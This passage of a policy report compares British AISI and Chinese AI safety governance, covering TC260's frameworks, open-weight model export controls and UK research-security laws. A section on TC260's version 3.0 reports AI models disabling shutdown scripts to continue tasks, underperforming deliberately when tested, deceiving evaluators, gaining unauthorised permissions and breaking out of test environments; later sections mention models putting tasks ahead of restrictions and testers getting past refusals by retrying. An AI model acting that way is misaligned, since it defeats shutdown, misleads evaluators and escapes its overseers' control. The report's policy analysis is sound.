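Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 added the danger that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed that developers keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. An appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first, and the countermeasures included circuit breakers for extreme situations. TC260 also expanded the discussion of effects on employment and introduced a way of grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, application and scale. It rewrote the safety guidelines to cover an AI system's whole life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

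Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and the largest additions to the framework deal with agents and robots. A new appendix on agents would have operators give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw an agent's credentials when it is taken out of use. OhmyNews compares these measures to personnel management and notes that version 3.0 also has five grades of risk.

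The most important additions for AISI concern how models behave. TC260 states in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human control. In the section on model safety, it lists models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. An accompanying box describes cases that developers and researchers have reported. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real external systems.

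TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations work. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can mislead testers at both AISI and Chinese laboratories, whatever their governments think about political speech.

Version 3.0 still lists the older concerns, including "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideological security, OhmyNews reports, and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. The Chinese list has grown to include most of AISI's concerns, so the two countries now share more concerns but may still rank them very differently.

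### Signals from the party leadership

Xi told the July 2026 conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* points out that this was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that he meant what safety researchers call alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. "Loss of control" could also mean that a government loses control of AI because criminals misuse it or because it spreads faster than regulators can follow.

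In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong. In May, he had said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese government had put AI safety up for discussion but hadn't made up its mind about it.

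Because the essay appeared in Qiushi, whose main readers are party officials, it is hard to argue that Chinese officials use the phrase "loss of control" only with foreigners. But the essay doesn't commit any ministry to action, and Britain and China could share this fear and still disagree about how to respond. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is itself the problem. A British proposal that treated China's progress as a danger would probably fail even if both countries defined AI risks identically.

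### A systematic comparison, without Britain

Selective quotation can make two countries look closer or further apart than they are. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach involved, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents at Georgetown University. Two authors independently rated how far the countries overlapped on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" if most of it showed different understandings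 or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
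| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The strong overlaps are on uncontroversial topics such as reliability. AISI's main subjects fall under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap varied. Both countries' documents covered chemical and biological weapons, though the American ones did so more often. Concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human oversight was much more common in the American documents, but the researchers found some evidence of it in the Chinese ones.

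The study can't measure overlap between Britain and China, because its sample contains no British documents. The American half is a poor substitute, because 161 of its 189 passages come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers also left out international declarations, including the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain and China both endorsed. Coding British documents in the same way would plausibly show similar overlap with China on dangerous capabilities, because the subjects AISI covers resemble those in Biden's order. It would plausibly show less overlap on licensing, because Britain does not license or register frontier models.

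The Chinese half is relevant to Britain, but it predates all three versions of TC260's framework, so it probably understates how much the Chinese now write about loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not calculate how consistently different readers would code the same passage, which makes the line between "moderate" and "weak" a matter of judgement.

### Two answers under two tests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a persuasive speech in favour of Taiwanese independence, and it does. The speech would pass a British misuse test because it would not help someone build a weapon, break into a network or commit another serious crime. But a Chinese reviewer using TC260's list would fail it as incitement to split the country.

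A developer can satisfy both testers, even though their standards appear to contradict each other. A refusal to write the speech would pass the Chinese test and would not fail the British one, because a misuse test does not require a model to write political speeches. The standards would conflict only if Britain's AISI penalised political censorship in its safety tests, which it does not.

Now suppose the user asks how to make a nerve agent from chemicals on general sale, and the chatbot gives instructions that work. This answer fails both tests, but the testers would classify it differently. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, has published a safety benchmark that covers hazardous chemicals. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT had put these under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. CAICT later renamed the category to refer to red lines.

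Whether a country treats chemical weapons as a content risk or a capability risk matters in harder cases. A content test checks whether an answer contains forbidden material, while a capability test measures how much easier the model makes an attack than a search engine would. If a trained chemist asks why a reaction keeps failing, and the chatbot suggests a different solvent without mentioning any weapon, the content test may find nothing wrong while the capability test records serious help. Two institutes that wanted to compare results on chemical weapons would first have to agree on which kind of test they were running. That would take some technical work, but neither country would have to change its law or its view of political speech.

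Some Chinese testers already assess risks other than content. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 model and found cases in which it put finishing a task ahead of its operating restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. A state-affiliated think tank tested Chinese coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports.

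### Guidance and enforcement

A sceptic can reply that most of this evidence of agreement comes from non-binding documents. The framework is guidance, and the rules that Chinese companies must follow are still mainly about content. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*) that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, but the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access to check.

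Several facts support the sceptic. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI research showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, acknowledged in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

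But guidance in China often leads to rules. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Wen points out that regulators can use the framework to assess companies even before it leads to rules. The framework is therefore better evidence of what the CAC may enforce in a few years than of what it enforces today.

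The objection also applies to Britain. No British regulator requires developers to prevent the dangers that AISI studies, so Britain, judged only by its enforced rules, would appear to have almost no view on frontier AI safety. How much enforcement matters depends on the collaboration. Scientists comparing ways to detect a model that hides its abilities need colleagues working on the same problem, and China has them. Negotiators of a binding agreement would also need to know that Chinese regulators will act on the problem.

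China has begun to draft a standard for AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that it would set mandatory safety requirements, and that a policy the CAC and two other bodies issued in May 2026 already treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The final standard could legally require Chinese companies to test whether an agent can break out of its sandbox, a danger that AISI can still only ask developers to let it investigate.

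## Open-weight models between promotion and restriction

AISI needs no one's permission to test a Chinese model whose weights are public. Its staff can also retrain such a model and study its inner workings, which they could not do through a service that the developer controls.

Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, though. If testers later find that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer can delete its own copy but not copies that others have downloaded. The developer of a closed model could block the users concerned, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model.

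Seven of the world's ten leading open-source models are Chinese, according to the newsletter China Policy. British testers have therefore had unusually good access to Chinese AI without any agreement between the two governments. In 2026 Chinese officials began preparing limits on that access.

### Why China promoted open weights

Scarce computing power is one reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). In 2025, America's four biggest technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents combined. If a developer cannot buy as much hardware as its rivals, it can publish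 its model and let programmers around the world improve it.

Publishing model weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software was written for the chips of the American company Nvidia, which makes it hard to switch to others. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips to it directly. However, Liang said that it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

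Free models give China influence abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have made more than 100,000 other models from the Qwen family. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards and governance norms that accompany them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". If he is right, open weights could narrow regulatory differences without negotiation, by moving other countries towards Chinese standards and norms.

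The last official motive is independence. A ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run it offline on confidential data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing counts sovereignty and economic development as parts of security, and that this explains why a government so concerned with control tolerates models it cannot recall.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release or withhold model weights. Li Zixuan of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said that American customers would not trust a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to open its models to enter their market. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back one of its strongest Qwen models to sell access to it. A Chinese developer's decision to withhold weights is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a government order.

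These are reasons to publish weights while China is short of chips and foreign customers are wary. They would weaken if either condition changed, and none of them depends on open weights being safe.

### Britain tests open weights but does not regulate them

Britain has no law specifically for open-weight models, and the closest thing to an official position comes from UK AISI. In a 2025 post on managing the models' risks, it called them the lifeblood of open research. It listed transparency, wide testing by outsiders and less concentrated markets among their benefits, and warned that they can spread harmful capabilities rapidly and irreversibly.

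AISI has also worked on a safeguard that remains effective after a model's weights are published. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material, and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, instead tried removing the material from the data before training. The filtered model did not acquire the dangerous capabilities even when the researchers trained it further (University of Oxford, 2025). Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge of software as attackers.

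Chinese developers and regulators are also interested in filtering training data. TC260 has proposed keeping sensitive data on weapons out of training, and Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyber attacks was a good but imperfect way to make open-weight models safer. British and Chinese scientists could compare filtering methods without exchanging any weights.

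In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

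The Chinese models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune them for the tasks.

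A second test shows how not having the weights limits British testers. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had opened the service a week earlier but did not release the weights until 27 July. According to CAISI (2026), the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the two bodies to some of their cyber tests, which widened the margin of error.

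Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It scored 32% on a benchmark of recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious result, whereas the strongest models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

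The two institutes name no Chinese partner in this work. AISI was working with the United States to test a Chinese model, and Chinese officials who already suspect foreign test reports of discrediting their industry may not have welcomed the results. Open weights let Britain examine Chinese models without China's involvement. They also make joint testing easier, because AISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same public files and compare scores without sharing anything secret.

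Britain's policy on using Chinese models could still come under American pressure. When the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on them, Chatham House urged Britain not to follow in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). It argued that a ban would hurt British firms that cannot afford the leading American models, and cited an estimate from a venture capital firm's blog that some 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It also pointed out that a ban based on nationality would not have prevented the worst incident of that month, which involved an American company's models running on American chips in an American data centre.

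That example shows that a model's origin is a poor guide to its danger, but it does not settle whether Britain should restrict some open-weight models of any origin. Chatham House proposes evaluating such models instead of banning them. A ban could make AISI's evaluations less useful, since British firms would have less reason to care about the results.

### The first Chinese proposals for limits

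By the spring of 2026, American companies were promoting open models of their own, and lawyers in China were asking which models the country could safely release openly, so the familiar contrast between an open China and a cautious West was already too simple. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models themselves, formed a coalition in March to build open models.

In May the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a round table on the subject. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers, which Cheung and Wang describe:

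- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology bearing on national security would, in principle, stay closed, or open only to a limited extent under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would use a list of prohibited cases, barring developers from publishing weights that would help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's test concerns the harm a particular model could do, which brings it close to AISI's work. Chen's tiers also depend on a technology's strategic value, so a harmless but commercially valuable model could be placed in the strictest tier.

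Some people in China do not want extra rules for open-weight models. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute argues that regulators should not simply copy the rules for closed models, because open-source communities have controls of their own, such as users who find and report flaws. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, since few people have the hardware to run them on a scale that would threaten China. The United States has that hardware, but it already has stronger models.

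By July, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, according to Reuters. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters's sources did not know when or even whether they would take effect. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University observed that the Chinese government already had the power to stop open releases. Since it had not done so, he inferred that officials were not yet worried enough about the security risks to intervene.

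Xi Jinping still supported open source in public. At the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he urged his audience to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, while warning about the speed of AI's progress (The Wire China, 2026). Later that month, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the logic of tiers to a general audience.

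### The thresholds of 16 October

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, for which exporters would need a licence.

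The entry that matters most for open weights covers the "core technology" of large models: weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The draft would restrict this technology if a model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform on numbers.
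- It has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights.
- It has world-leading ability, which a note defines as a place in the global top ten on public evaluations.

The conditions are alternatives, so a model that meets only the second still needs a licence. A separate entry restricts models trained on China's "important data" and offered as services. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator broadly defines such data as information whose leakage could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would prohibit export if the model was trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

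The same newspaper article, a Bloomberg report, combines the data condition with the size condition, implying that a model with two trillion parameters is covered only if its developer used important data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) treat them as two separate entries. Their reading is more convincing because the entry on important data has its own exclusions. It does not cover a model if the important data are lawfully available to the public, or if they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several further conditions, including that the model's answers do not reproduce the important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that neither exclusion exempts a model from the entry on core technology.

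The compute threshold resembles those in American rules. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ operations in its 2023 order on AI, and California uses the same figure in its law on frontier models, as ChinaTalk (2026) notes. Chinese officials have moved closer to foreign regulation on this one number, though Britain has no equivalent threshold.

The top-ten condition is much less predictable. ChinaTalk's translation of the note lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety performance and training efficiency, followed by "etc." The ministries say only that the rankings should come from mainstream Chinese or foreign testers and large platforms. Taken literally, the condition could require a developer to get a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. An AISI ranking might help to trigger the control if Chinese officials counted AISI as a mainstream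 foreign tester.

Other entries cover tools that safety researchers use. The draft would restrict some AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, as well as detectors of AI-generated media that are at least 98% accurate. It would prohibit technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. British and Chinese laboratories building a better deepfake detector together might need a licence before the Chinese side could share its work, although published papers would be exempt.

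### Exemptions, automatic licences and registration

The ministries left three broad ways for Chinese AI to reach foreigners. The first is through the public domain, because the controls no longer apply to a technology once a developer has released it as open source or described it in a paper.

Use over the internet is also exempt, because foreign customers who reach a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface receive answers and not the technology itself. The Commerce Ministry likewise exempts lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad, however, counts as an export.

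The ministry has promised automatic licences for some exports that remain controlled, including open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research and development that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could proceed upon registration. Shivam's (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that the promise is clear enough to rely on. These exports would still need a licence, and the ministry could withdraw the automatic treatment.

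The announcement requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register the export with the Commerce Ministry first, even if it was already under way. This requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad and bringing its Chinese owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim scheme in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks officials are gathering data to decide what to license.

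DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, showed within a week that registration need not stop a release. On 22 October, the state-run commentary account Yuyuan Tantian announced that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to the technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Two companies chosen by state media are a small and favourable sample, but they show that the ministry was still allowing releases.

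The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a legal briefing dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals. The registration duty therefore remains in force, while the licences, exemptions and automatic approvals may still change.

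Some Chinese companies have already restricted their models, although the export ban is still a draft. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. They connect these choices to the draft, but Alibaba had commercial reasons for closing its best models before the draft existed, so its decision is weaker evidence of the draft's influence than the changes to cyber abilities. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still allowing open models to be released while making clear that it can stop them.

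### Kimi K3 against the thresholds

The three conditions are alternatives, so a model has to meet only one of them. Kimi K3 exceeds the two-trillion-parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot's figure in TechInformed.

The compute threshold takes some arithmetic. The usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects it, which gives the factor of six. Only "active" parameters count because many large models, including Kimi K3, use a small share of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts.

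Suppose, for illustration, that Kimi K3 has 60 billion active parameters and that Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

about a seventh of the threshold. Moonshot would have had to use nearly 280 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that kind. The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed figures. With 95 billion active parameters, the number suggested by the name of Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the result is still only 2.3 × 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ChinaTalk reports, and estimates that no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold by 20 October.

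Someone who mistakenly used all 2.8 trillion parameters in the formula would get 6.7 × 10²⁶ and conclude that Kimi K3 was far over the compute threshold. In fact, a rule based only on compute would miss every Chinese model released so far. The parameter condition covers four: Kimi K3, two Qwen models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. But it is easier to evade, because a developer can stay under the limit by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition might still cover such a model. It would probably have covered Kimi K3, which led a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming when it was released.

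The control would still not cover Kimi K3, because Moonshot published the model's weights in July, but the draft matters for its successors. ChinaTalk points out that the draft creates a perverse incentive for developers to rush out their largest models before the ministries finish the rule, which leaves less time for safety testing.

### Sending unpublished weights to London

If Moonshot trained a successor of the same size and wanted AISI to examine it before launch, the draft's requirements would depend on how AISI got access.

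| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes the weights and AISI downloads them | Publication counts as an export, with an automatic licence promised. Later downloads are free of control. |
| Moonshot sends unpublished weights to AISI's computers | An export that needs a licence. The list of automatic licences does not mention safety testing. |
| Moonshot runs the model on its own servers outside China | Moving the model abroad is an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence. |
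| AISI uses the model over the internet while it stays in China | Exempt from the control on large models. |

Sending the weights privately would almost certainly count as an export, even if Moonshot kept all its intellectual property and AISI promised to delete the files. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that licensing technology for use abroad is enough to count, and cite the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must already register. An unpaid loan would not clearly be exempt either, since the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. Moonshot might argue that the test was joint research using foreign resources and so qualified for an automatic licence. That would be plausible if its own scientists took part, but less so if AISI only examined the model and sent back a report.

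The draft would thus make it easier for Moonshot to publish the weights than to share them with AISI alone. Chinese officials probably did not intend this. They seem to have been thinking of foreign customers and open-source programmers, and to have overlooked a safety institute that wants to examine the weights before release.

Access over the internet would partly solve the problem. AISI could test how the model responds to prompts, but it could not retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or examine its inner workings for signs of deception. It would also have to send its test questions to a server in China. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, among the benefits of open weights, and British officials would have good reason to keep their most dangerous questions off a Chinese company's computers.

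China could remove most of the obstacle by adding independent safety evaluation to the cases that qualify for automatic approval. Moonshot could still decline to cooperate, but a willing company would face less delay. Copying the Chinese catalogue into British law would not help, because Moonshot would still need its licence.

### Restriction and outside scrutiny

The case for restricting some open weights has become stronger as the models have become more capable. AISI's tests found that cheap models with weak safeguards were a few months behind the best closed models, and the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The Zhipu engineer's point about scarce hardware may hold for threats to a whole country, but a hacker attacking one company does not need a data centre when a long attack run costs between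 one and fifty dollars.

Delaying an open release is also valuable. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. It recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with two closed American models. If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, open models of that strength would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns against using its results to predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. Even so, a government that holds back one unusually capable open model for six months could roughly double the time defenders have.

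Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction can make the world less safe. When people lose legal access to a model and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators, so authorities see less of what they do. He also points out that closed models share one of the main weaknesses of open ones, because retraining can remove their safeguards. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

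His evidence for displacement comes largely from other kinds of control, such as the American export rules that one network evaded to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smuggling shows that buyers will evade a ban when the goods are valuable, but chips are an imperfect comparison for weights. Leaked weights are far easier to copy than chips, but weights that a company never releases are hard to smuggle without first breaking into its computers. The retraining example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI can close an account or end the service, and no one can do that to a downloaded model.

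Gomes is more persuasive about visibility. AISI could measure the gap between Chinese and American models because it could run the Chinese ones without any Chinese company controlling the terms. If the best Chinese models are no longer released with open weights, AISI will need their developers' consent to test them, as it already does with Anthropic and OpenAI, but without the working relationships it has built with those firms. It would then probably learn of a dangerous Chinese capability later, perhaps from an attack. Gomes proposes chips that can prove what they are running, overseen by an international body comparable to the nuclear inspectorate. This would address the problem, but it would take years, and chips already in use would lack the feature.

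A less ambitious compromise is to delay publication to allow time for testing. *Beyond the Binary: A nuanced path for open-weight advanced AI* (2026) rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models, and the Chinese company Z.ai has already tried something in between. Before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. A foreign institute could have helped at that point, when its findings could still change what Z.ai released. But under the October draft, Z.ai would be most likely to need a licence to send AISI the weights before they are published.

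## National security, secrecy and research controls

The laws most likely to stop a joint British and Chinese AI safety project are those the two governments introduced to keep weapons technology from spreading, catch spies, screen investments and protect secrets. All of them would still apply if Britain and China adopted identical AI rules. A researcher who complains that "regulation" blocked a project may well mean one of these laws, which makes differences between the two countries' AI rules look more harmful than they are.

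### British controls on knowledge and people

British export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, researchers may need a licence to send software or technical information abroad if it relates to an item on the official lists of military and dual-use goods (both civilian and military uses). They may also need one if they know or suspect that the recipient wants it for weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Joint Unit in the Department for Business and Trade decides licence applications, and breaking the rules can lead to up to ten years in prison.

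Information that is already public needs no licence, and basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a specific practical aim, usually needs none either. Safety testing fits the basic research exemption badly, because testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon has a specific practical aim. The exemption for public information does not cover unpublished drafts, so academics need a licence to send a draft containing controlled information to a foreign journal for review. Once the paper is published, anyone can send it freely.

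UK export controls depend on where information goes, not on the recipient's nationality. A scientist in Manchester needs a licence to email a controlled method to Shanghai, but not to explain it to a Chinese colleague in the same room, unless the scientist suspects it is intended for use in weapons.

Under the UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*, most foreign nationals need an Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) certificate before they do postgraduate or professional research in Britain in any of several dozen subjects, including AI, computer science and microbiology. The Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, part of the Foreign Office, issues the certificates. Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not. A Chinese student can take a taught master's degree in AI without a certificate but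 needs one for a PhD. Anyone who starts research in a listed subject without a certificate breaches a condition of their visa and may lose the right to stay.

According to the University of Cambridge, even short-term visitors need a certificate to do research in a listed field, but not to attend a conference, meeting or workshop. A safety researcher from Shanghai could therefore present an experiment at a Cambridge workshop without a certificate, but would need one to repeat the experiment there if the work fell in a listed field.

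The best-documented refusal is a few years old. Bloomberg's *Crackdown on Chinese Students Raises Fears for UK Tech Ambitions* (2024) describes the case of Luo, a Chinese engineer whom Cambridge had accepted for a PhD in 2021. The Foreign Office refused him a certificate without giving a reason. He applied 15 more times, proposing subjects he hoped would look less sensitive, then moved to a field outside the scheme. The overall refusal rate had risen almost tenfold in four years. Ministers cite national security in declining to publish refusals by country, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, so nobody outside government can tell how Chinese applicants fare now. The widely reported problems with British student visas in 2026 are separate and mainly affect applicants from countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria. Business Standard's *UK study visa refusals affect university offers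 to foreign students* (2026) quotes a university leader who expects these problems to make universities recruit more in China, where visa refusal rates are lower.

### Investment and intellectual property

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a purchase that might endanger national security, attach conditions to it, or block it. It affects research because algorithms, software and other intellectual property count as assets. If a Shanghai company pays for a project at a British university and gains the right to use the resulting software, it has acquired an asset, according to the UK government's guidance for universities, *National Security and Investment Act*. The university doesn't have to notify anyone, but ministers can call the deal in for assessment, and are more likely to do so in 17 sensitive areas, including AI and synthetic biology. Companies that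 break the Act risk fines of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals risk five years in prison, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *National Security and Investment Act*.

Ministers seldom block deals. In 2025–26 they received 1,324 notifications and imposed conditions or prohibitions in nine cases, including one prohibited acquisition, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). They called in 60 deals, four of which the parties abandoned. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* lists academic research, defence and advanced materials among the main sectors of the abandoned deals. Chinese investors attract far more attention than others. In an earlier year, deals with links to China made up 32% of those called in but less than 2% of notifications, according to Dechert's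 *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. A university planning a joint project with a Chinese company is therefore more likely to face questions, and probably delay, than a ban.

### The National Security Act and MI5's alert

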